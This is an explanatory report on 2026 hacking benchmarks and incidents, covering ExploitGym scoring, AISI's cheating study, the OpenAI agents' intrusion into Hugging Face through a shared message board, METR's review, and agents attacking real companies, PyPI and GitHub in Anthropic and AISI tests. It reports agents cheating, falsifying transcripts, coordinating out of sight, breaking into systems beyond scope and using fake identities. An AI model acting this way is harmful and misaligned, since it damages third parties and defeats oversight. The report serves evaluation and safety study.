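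A model might also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Its score would look the same as a genuine failure, and a developer who trusted it might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Wang and colleagues report no evidence of this. They describe Opus 4.7 as drawing premature conclusions about the flaws, not trying to hide its ability.

An evaluator could use the kernelCTF tasks, whose flaws people have already exploited, to check whether a low score understates a model's ability. If the model says some of the flaws can't be exploited, the evaluator could tell it that working exploits exist and run those tasks again. A much higher second score would show that the first was too low, but not that the model had held back on purpose, because the hint would also help an honest model that gives up too easily.

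### When the answer is available elsewhere

A benchmark score can be too high if the solutions were in the model's training data, because the model may pass by recalling them rather than working them out. This is called contamination. ExploitGym's kernelCTF tasks are the most exposed because exploits and detailed explanations of their flaws have been published. Many of the other tasks have no complete public solution, which makes impossible tasks hard to identify but also leaves models with less to memorise.

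Newer flaws, such as those in OpenAI's set of browser flaws from summer 2026, reduce the problem only until a later model trains on data that include the fixes and any published exploits.

An agent can also look for an existing solution during the run. When OpenAI reviewed its models' behaviour in training, it found that most cheating involved taking answers from public websites or from a program's version history. An agent without web access can therefore still find the answer if the files it is given include the later fix.

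A score can also mislead when agents can predict the flags, even if each environment gets a new one. In the July 2026 runs at OpenAI, agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could calculate the correct one for any of their tasks. One agent extracted the real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. A correct flag in those runs therefore didn't prove that the agent had attacked anything. Evaluators can prevent this by generating each flag at random and storing it only in the target.

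METR concludes that the agents could have gotten perfect scores just by submitting the flags they had calculated. They hesitated because they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would check how they got the flags. METR did not closely examine what the agents eventually submitted, so the effect on OpenAI's results is unknown.

Benchmarks that are not specifically about hacking have similar weaknesses. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 command-line tasks from popular open benchmarks in which an agent can pass without solving the task as intended. It includes 3,632 runs that got round the automatic check and 2,352 legitimate ones, from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Because the collection includes only tasks with a known weakness, it can't show what share of all benchmark tasks are unsound, and the number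 of runs doesn't measure how often a model would cheat in normal use. Evaluators can use its many known cases to test their detection methods.

### Checking the route to the flag

ExploitGym's second check is whether the agent used the specified flaw to obtain its flag. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reproduces the instructions, which require the flaw to contribute something useful to the attack, such as access to memory that the program should have protected. An agent that triggers the flaw but gets in through another one doesn't meet this requirement.

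Wang and colleagues checked most of the successful runs with two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each judge received the transcript, the finished exploit, the original crashing input and a description of the flaw. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs, or about 94 per cent, and a person decided the rest.

To test the judges, two of the paper's authors labelled 59 successful runs by hand and set aside one that neither could classify. GPT-5.5 matched the human answer on all 58 remaining runs, and Claude matched it on 56. Claude was too lenient in both of its errors, where it accepted an attack that had used an unrelated flaw.

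Those errors matter because Claude was the only judge for the runs Anthropic carried out, including Mythos Preview's. Claude wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 runs the humans had rejected. At the same rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 passes would be false. Two errors are too few to estimate the rate well, but even with several times as many false passes, Mythos Preview would still be ahead of GPT-5.5, which had 120 passes.

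The human reviewers in the test labelled only whether an exploit reached and triggered the faulty code, while the instructions also require the flaw to contribute to the exploit. The judges' good results therefore don't show that they can recognise an exploit that triggers the specified flaw but gains nothing from it. Any such judge also depends on an accurate transcript, and some agents in the July runs falsified the results of their own commands.

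METR found that OpenAI's version of the benchmark left out this second check, so a score from that version is only a count of flags. If OpenAI used the same method for the 42.4 per cent it later reported for GPT-6 Astra, it is fairer to compare that score with Mythos Preview's 25.2 per cent for all flags than with its 17.5 per cent for the specified flaw. Astra would still be well ahead, but by 17.2 percentage points rather than 24.9.

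### AISI's study of cheating

The ExploitGym results show how often agents obtained a flag by another route, but not how often they tried and failed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measures attempts. It counts a run as cheating if the agent goes outside the task's scope or breaks the rules to take a shortcut, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

AISI gave the models its usual kind of hacking task, with a flag to find and rules on what they could attack, and didn't prompt them to cheat. Another language model then read each transcript and marked any cheating in individual actions and in the run as a whole. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cases that people had found by hand to estimate how much cheating it missed. The rates are minimum estimates because the monitor may still have missed some attempts.

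All five models cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which gives its rate a margin of error of about three percentage points either way if the runs are independent. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, but probably not the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

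Common ways of going beyond the test included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the agent used an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A faulty task can lower a score if the agent fails because of the fault, or raise it if the agent finds a way to pass without solving the task.

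AISI also tested whether the models would admit to cheating when asked. They did so inconsistently, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often described a forbidden action as permitted. Either way, an evaluator who relied on their answers would miss many attempts to cheat.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, because the model determines when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of its cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway. AISI could not include GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 in this part of the study because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

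For these reasons, people at AISI read transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. AISI says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected its published scores. This is reassuring about cheating that reviewers can recognise, but it can't rule out a method that none of them noticed. Checking also takes time, which evaluators may not have if developers release models faster.

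### Scoring a run that cheated

An evaluator who detects cheating can count the flag as a pass, count the run as a failure, exclude the run, or repeat it after closing the shortcut. Wang and colleagues published flag counts that show how the first three choices affect the score. Most of the unintended routes in their data were attacks through a flaw other than the intended one.

| Model | Flags captured | Flags through the specified flaw | Score if every flag counts | Score if other routes count as failures | Score without the other-route runs |
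|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 25.2% | 17.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 23.4% | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 7.2% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Mythos Preview solved 8 per cent more tasks than GPT-5.5 if every flag counts, and 31 per cent more if only flags captured through the specified flaw count. The choice also reverses the order of the two weakest models, since GLM-5.1 captured more flags than Opus 4.7 but fewer through the specified flaw.

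Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. That assumption is often too generous, because an agent is more likely to look for a shortcut when it is stuck. The effect is small in ExploitGym because the scores are low, but it can be large on an easier test. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 honestly and cheats successfully on 20. Its score is 80 per cent if every flag counts, 60 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 75 per cent if the cheating runs are left out.

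In this example, the model's success rate without cheating could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. It may have cheated on tasks it could not solve, or it may have found a shortcut before seriously trying. Repeating those 20 tasks with the shortcut closed would give a better estimate. The new results should replace the old ones, so that the model doesn't benefit from an extra chance. The evaluator also has to check that the agent hasn't found another shortcut.

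The right rule also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A measure of general hacking skill could count attacks through a different flaw, but not calculated flags. Breaking into a server outside the test may take more skill than the task, so recording it only as a failure would make a dangerous model look weak. The evaluator can avoid this by publishing the rate of honest passes alongside a separate count of what the agents did by other routes. If an agent tries to cheat, fails and then solves the task properly, it should keep its pass, but the attempt should count towards its rate of cheating.

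The choice of scoring rule could even decide which of two leading models ranks first. On AISI's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 2.8 percentage points higher than Mythos Preview. In the cheating study, GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 11.4 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. If those rates also held on AISI's hardest short tasks and many of the attempts had succeeded, the scoring rule could have changed the order.

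## What happened in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of agents' attempts to cheat on ExploitGym. The agents were inside the company's production systems from July 11 to 13, 2026. By then, agents at OpenAI had spent about two months misusing the server that supplied software to their sandboxes, and some OpenAI staff had noticed.

### Notes on a shared server

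The server ran Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, and many of the agents used the same login. One agent could save a file there and another could open it, although OpenAI never intended the agents to communicate this way.

On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by accident. The agent tried and failed to get online through the package service, leaving a file there. On May 12, an agent that was missing a protein database file guessed that another agent might have it and saved a note asking for it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI calls the result a "message board". The agents' login already allowed them to save files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw to create it.

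By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. On the same day, more than six weeks before the July break-in, OpenAI agents in an unrelated research run found six Hugging Face login tokens that strangers had exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode is connected to the break-in.

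A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around that time. But the leaders responsible for handling security incidents still did not know about the board in early July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to the run. They saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack, since the responders knew about both problems two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

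The agents kept control of the package service for another week, until their heavy use of it caused an outage late on July 4. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised account and software that the agents had installed. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route to administrator control. A fresh copy of the service was running early on July 6, and replacing the old one erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

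These repairs closed one route to administrator control. The agents still shared a service that could fetch things from the internet, and they soon found new ways to misuse it.

### A call for help

OpenAI then started tens of thousands of ExploitGym runs with several models, and many runs lasted days. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service.

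METR traces the main new message board to one agent that had concluded its task was impossible and left a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Those 1,200 were a small minority, no more than 6 per cent of the total even if OpenAI started only 20,000 runs. METR studied only agents that had used the board, so its figures don't show why the others didn't use it.

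The agents on the board soon divided up the work. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When METR picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to this one. But the coordination often broke down. In one message that OpenAI quotes, an agent complains that others are blocking its work on Hugging Face's servers and have ignored its requests to pause.

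Much of this work was meant to fool a check on how the agents had obtained their flags, but OpenAI's scorer didn't perform that check. Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs that could show them how the scorer worked.

### Inside Hugging Face

On July 9, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was using to run CyberGym. The application gave them a more convenient route to the internet, and they later used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

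On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. For the rest of the day, agents tried to create accounts and asked for access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, but many agents got no reply or were trying to get datasets they had no way to request.

Shortly before 05:00 UTC on July 11, an agent obtained confidential information from one of Hugging Face's servers, including credentials for its production systems, which run the service that customers use. Hundreds of agents then switched from other work to Hugging Face. At about 16:00, one of them ran its own commands on a production worker, a machine that processes the datasets users upload. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

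By the end, they had run code on 41 production workers, taken full control of at least one underlying machine and copied four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform.

METR estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined, though some may have helped only briefly.

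At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the agents' control ended their runs, but doesn't know what. The attack might have gone much further if these agents had kept running.

Even so, the remaining agents did some of the most serious damage. Early on July 13 they copied Hugging Face's source code. Later that day they altered one of its private repositories and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never became part of Hugging Face's product. The company cut off their access the same day.

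OpenAI says none of this raised the agents' test scores, since most of the agents already had a flag that its scorer would have accepted.

### The two models

METR attributes about 95 per cent of the attacking agents to an internal research model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. If about 700 agents took part, roughly 35 ran Sol. The research model is similar in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and says it never intended to release the model.

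Sol's part was small but serious. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face worker by repeating an attack that another agent had developed. Other Sol agents copied private data, and one put some of it in a public dataset. A publicly available model could therefore carry out parts of the attack, at least when its filters were off and it could build on other agents' discoveries.

The 5 per cent figure doesn't show how likely Sol was to join, because OpenAI hasn't published how many runs each model had. About 10 per cent of the transcripts that METR obtained by searching for the message board came from Sol. If Sol made up 5 per cent of the attackers, its agents may have been less likely to join than the research model's. But these shares are rough, and the two models' agents may have had different budgets or run at different times.

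Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's products use. METR thinks these safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

### The other victims

Outside Hugging Face, the best-documented victim is the Modal customer whose application the agents took over. Modal says its own platform "and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agents also found credentials exposed online for a user at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used that person's account to store stolen credentials and attack files from July 9 to 13. OpenAI has found no sign that the agents affected Organization 1 beyond that account.

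In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. The agents only read from two of them. OpenAI also found a few accounts that its agents had accessed in other evaluations.

The agents took private data from some Hugging Face users. They downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. They also copied a smaller private CyberGym archive and uploaded it in encrypted form to a public part of the site.

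JFrog's other customers faced a different kind of risk because they use the same software. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, writes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. The agents may not have used all eight in the attack, since OpenAI also reported flaws that its models found during the subsequent review.

The agents also targeted OpenAI's own network. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a group of research machines and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. That same day, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator control of that service. Rebuilding one service or replacing one model was therefore not enough to end the intrusion. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

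### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. It uses language models to sort through security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the attack. On July 16 it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model powered the agents or who was running it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

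Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. The analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company says it took hours instead of days.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the runs that afternoon. They still had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face.

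The two companies' investigations connected on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials from the same set during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account in its investigation.

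OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible. In that first statement, it credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. This is true only in a limited sense, because the alert came six days after the attack had ended and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. If Hugging Face hadn't investigated its break-in, OpenAI might have taken much longer to recognise what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

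In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down every run of the research model's family, but it found and stopped another on July 29.

### Hugging Face's own timeline

OpenAI and METR both worked mainly from OpenAI's data, while Hugging Face's technical timeline, published on July 27, draws on separate evidence. According to the timeline, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered logs from a computer environment that the agents had used, matched them with records from its own platform, and decrypted most of the hidden commands. It identified about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

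Hugging Face's start date for the attack is two days earlier than OpenAI's start date for the compromise because Hugging Face includes the agents' preparations on other parties' systems. The total covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so it may be too low.

According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face found that most of the agents' actions failed. This was little protection, since agents that can try thousands of actions need only some of them to work. But because so many failed, the total number of actions is a better measure of the agents' persistence than of the damage.

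The daily action counts support METR's finding, from the messages the agents sent each other, that the attack grew and then faded. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 3,779 actions for July 9 and 1,135 for July 10. The count rose to 7,677 on July 11, when hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face. It fell to 3,892 on July 12, after the main coordinators had stopped, and to 1,130 on July 13.

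### The outside investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

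The agreement covered seven questions. The researchers could ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, and how they reasoned. The researchers could also examine whether the agents concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour.

The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. It also ended on July 13, before the agents took control of the research machines. METR therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings or of how the company discovered the attack. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

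The researchers' evidence improved over the three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection would make joining the attack look more common than it was. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The two overlapping sets came to about 1,300 transcripts in total.

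To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Many of the transcripts were missing short stretches, so the researchers could see only a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

OpenAI had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI withheld exact figures about the runs and their budgets, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often an agent with the opportunity to join the attack did so. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR paraphrased the rest.

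METR also discloses that it wants AI companies to keep inviting outside researchers after serious incidents. It says this influenced some of its choices in drafting and editing the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

The biggest weakness is probably the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

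Sol's summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they described. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Sol agents had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that its AI analysts sometimes lied, though it noticed no cases. METR's account of what a particular agent did is therefore less reliable than its account of the attack as a whole, which agrees well with Hugging Face's.

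### A disagreement about the records

OpenAI said that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors see. This appears to conflict with METR's finding of small falsifications in about 7 per cent of transcripts. Both accounts might be true, since OpenAI's covers only the attempts it observed, and METR may have read a different version of the records from the one the graders use. But METR guesses that a scorer checking the agents' methods would have read transcripts like the ones METR was given. If so, either OpenAI missed these cases or its statement is too broad.

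METR counted at least 96 affected transcripts and expects the true number to be somewhat higher, because its AI analysts missed some that the researchers knew about. It found no agent that used a falsification to fake a successful attack, but a more careful agent would have been harder to spot.

The copied messages from the board may also be incomplete or altered. OpenAI copied them on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the machines that held them, so the agents could have deleted or changed messages first. METR thinks this is unlikely because the attempts it saw all failed and the agents had little reason to try, but it had no transcripts from July 19 to check.

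## In which other tests have agents acted on real systems?

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. On July 30, 2026, it reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations, and in September it added a fourth case, from January. AISI reported a separate incident on August 4. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, and Anthropic's agents had it by mistake, so none of them had to break through a sandbox to get online.

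### Told that there was no internet

Anthropic's four cases all come from capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The machines were actually online because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompts also set no limits on where an agent could look for the flag. The models ran without Anthropic's misuse filters but still had their safety training.

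The false statement about the internet gave an agent some reason to treat whatever it could reach as part of the exercise. Hacking tests often contain realistic companies and websites, so a target that looks real may not be. But an agent can also keep believing a false statement despite evidence against it. The four cases differ mainly in how much of this evidence the agent had and how it responded.

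### Outside systems mistaken for the exercise

The January case looks most like an honest mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail, and it tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts it kept looking for the target, found an outside party's machine, and took administrator control of it. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier, and read one person's private information. The run stopped when the agent used up its token budget.

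In its September assessment, Anthropic classified the reasoning that the agent wrote between actions. The agent treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of passages and considered that they might belong to somebody else in about 1 per cent. It never asked whether it had permission. In one passage from that 1 per cent, it wrote that the machines were probably not part of its challenge, but it did not follow up on this doubt. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the other three.

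An unreleased research model, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, also lost its target, which the test environment shut down after 24 hours while the agent was still working. The agent searched for the target, found that it could reach what looked like the internet, and checked whether this was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets, decided that some neighbouring machines were meant for other contestants, and broke into a company's system. Much later it recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

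This agent misread plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed a fresh copy of the model each observation from the period of checking, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copy classified 66 per cent of them as signs of the real internet, while the agent had classified only 31 per cent that way. The error also let the agent continue with the task, which it could do only if the machines were fair targets.

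Anthropic reran the model many times from the moment it recognised the company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns, though it might have stopped later in many of the others. In July, Anthropic had cited this agent's restraint as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models, but the reruns suggest that the restraint owed a good deal to luck.

### A company that the agent knew was real

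In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In one run, after about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the right target, it came across a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read private data and chat histories, and deleted a user's account. It lost access when the company's system stopped responding. Agents also attacked this company in three other runs of the same test.

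In all four runs, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. It wrongly assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise and was therefore in scope. A real company could have agreed to take part, but the agent's only evidence for this was the similar name and the fact that it could reach the site.

Anthropic tested this explanation by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing what it has just seen. Without edits, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system in about 69 per cent of reruns. Adding a record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate, to 67 per cent. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those reruns the agent only read data. A firm instruction from the operator reduced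 it to zero.

Anthropic also inserted questions at different points in the attack. The agent answered that the company was real 89 per cent of the time and that it had authorisation 75 per cent of the time. When asked who had given that authorisation, it answered every time that nobody had. Such answers depend on how the question is worded, so they are weaker evidence than the reruns, but both suggest that the agent knew the company was real and attacked it on an assumption of permission that it hardly ever examined.

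### The malicious package

Claude Mythos 5's case is harder to classify. To reach its fictional target, the agent decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python packages. It spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the software, and 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI's automatic checks removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter the live database of the company that owned the system.

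Early in the run, the agent wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the registry was real. It then convinced itself that the internet around it was simulated, partly because the clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. When the security companies' systems began to install the package, the agent described them as scripted parts of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic said that the agent had believed it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that claim, because it had relied on what the agent wrote about itself. The company now suspects that the written belief was at least partly an excuse, and several experiments point that way:

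- Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79 per cent of the run's tool outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the agent had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions.
- Soon after the agent committed itself to the plan, it admitted a possible effect on real systems in up to 88 per cent of its answers to inserted questions. By the time it published the package, the rate was close to zero, although the evidence had not become any weaker.
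- At the point where the agent settled on publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said so from about 11 to 88 per cent. It carried on in about 45 per cent of reruns either way.

One result supports the view that the agent really believed it was in a simulation. In reruns where a line in the output stated that the server was live on the public internet, the agent never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22 per cent of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. An agent that was pretending to believe in a simulation would have had no obvious reason to stop. Anthropic also found no sign that the agent was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

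Anthropic also used a tool that tries to translate the model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the agent called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output described them as real. The tool's output can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The records therefore can't establish whether the agent knew its surroundings were real, but they show that ordinary signs of this had little effect on what it did. Those signs would have made a careful human tester stop and ask.

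### Fake identities in AISI's tests

AISI's agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag, according to Hexnode. AISI had given them internet access to download tools, without stating any limits. Unlike Anthropic's agents, they had not been told anything false. Their online activity from July 25 to 28 was in some ways more elaborate than that of Anthropic's agents.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding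 tools, to run malicious code.

One agent publicly offered help to others working on the same challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol took over such an account, signed up with outside services and made a malicious server on its test machine accessible from the internet.

AISI noticed the activity on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm, though a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment made for that purpose. AISI concedes that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

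AISI can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes its evidence as mixed. Its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, refers carefully to "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". The edits that made the code look harmless suggest that the agent expected objections and wanted to avoid discovery. But an agent that thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise might have made the same edits to win. Reruns like Anthropic's could show whether the agent would stop if told clearly that the maintainer was a real person.

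### What 10 runs out of 122 can show

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, but they fell in only 10 of the 122 runs. The run is the better unit for a rate, because one agent can take many connected actions in pursuit of a single plan. Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent. To allow for chance, a 95 per cent interval can be calculated with Wilson's formula, which works well for small counts:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

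Here p is the observed rate, 0.082, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. If AISI repeated the experiment many times with independent runs, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the underlying rate.

The models differed widely, which the average does not show. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

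| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which models AISI tested. It would have been 1 in 79, or 1.3 per cent, without Mythos 5, and about 21 per cent with Mythos 5 alone.

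The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. An agent that finds another agent's accounts and instructions is more likely to follow its example. If AISI's runs were only as informative as 61 independent runs, the overall interval would widen to roughly 3.6 to 17.8 per cent. Nobody has published enough about the links between the runs to calculate the right correction. Shared accounts also make the models harder to compare, since Sol's one case relied on something an earlier agent had left.

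Test conditions matter at least as much. In some runs, AISI had set up the prompt wrongly, so the task appeared to have no solution within the intended scope. That probably raised the rate, though AISI says agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The same models could have a far lower rate in a test with a solvable task and a sealed network, while longer runs or a more persistent model could raise it.

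Such a rate means little outside its own test. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI's rate was 1 in 12. This nearly two-thousandfold difference doesn't measure how much safer Anthropic's tests were, because AISI knows that all 122 of its agents had internet access, while Anthropic reviewed runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic hasn't said in how many of those runs an agent really had the chance to attack an outside system, or a failed task that gave it a reason to.

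### The cases nobody has found or published

The number of known cases is a minimum. Ynet's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* reports that the January intrusion went undetected until August, even though Anthropic had reviewed its records in July. The AI agents that searched for relevant transcripts in that review overlooked a set of runs that had also been online. Anthropic found those runs while collecting transcripts for METR.

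The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of "similar or worse severity", which does not rule out less severe ones.

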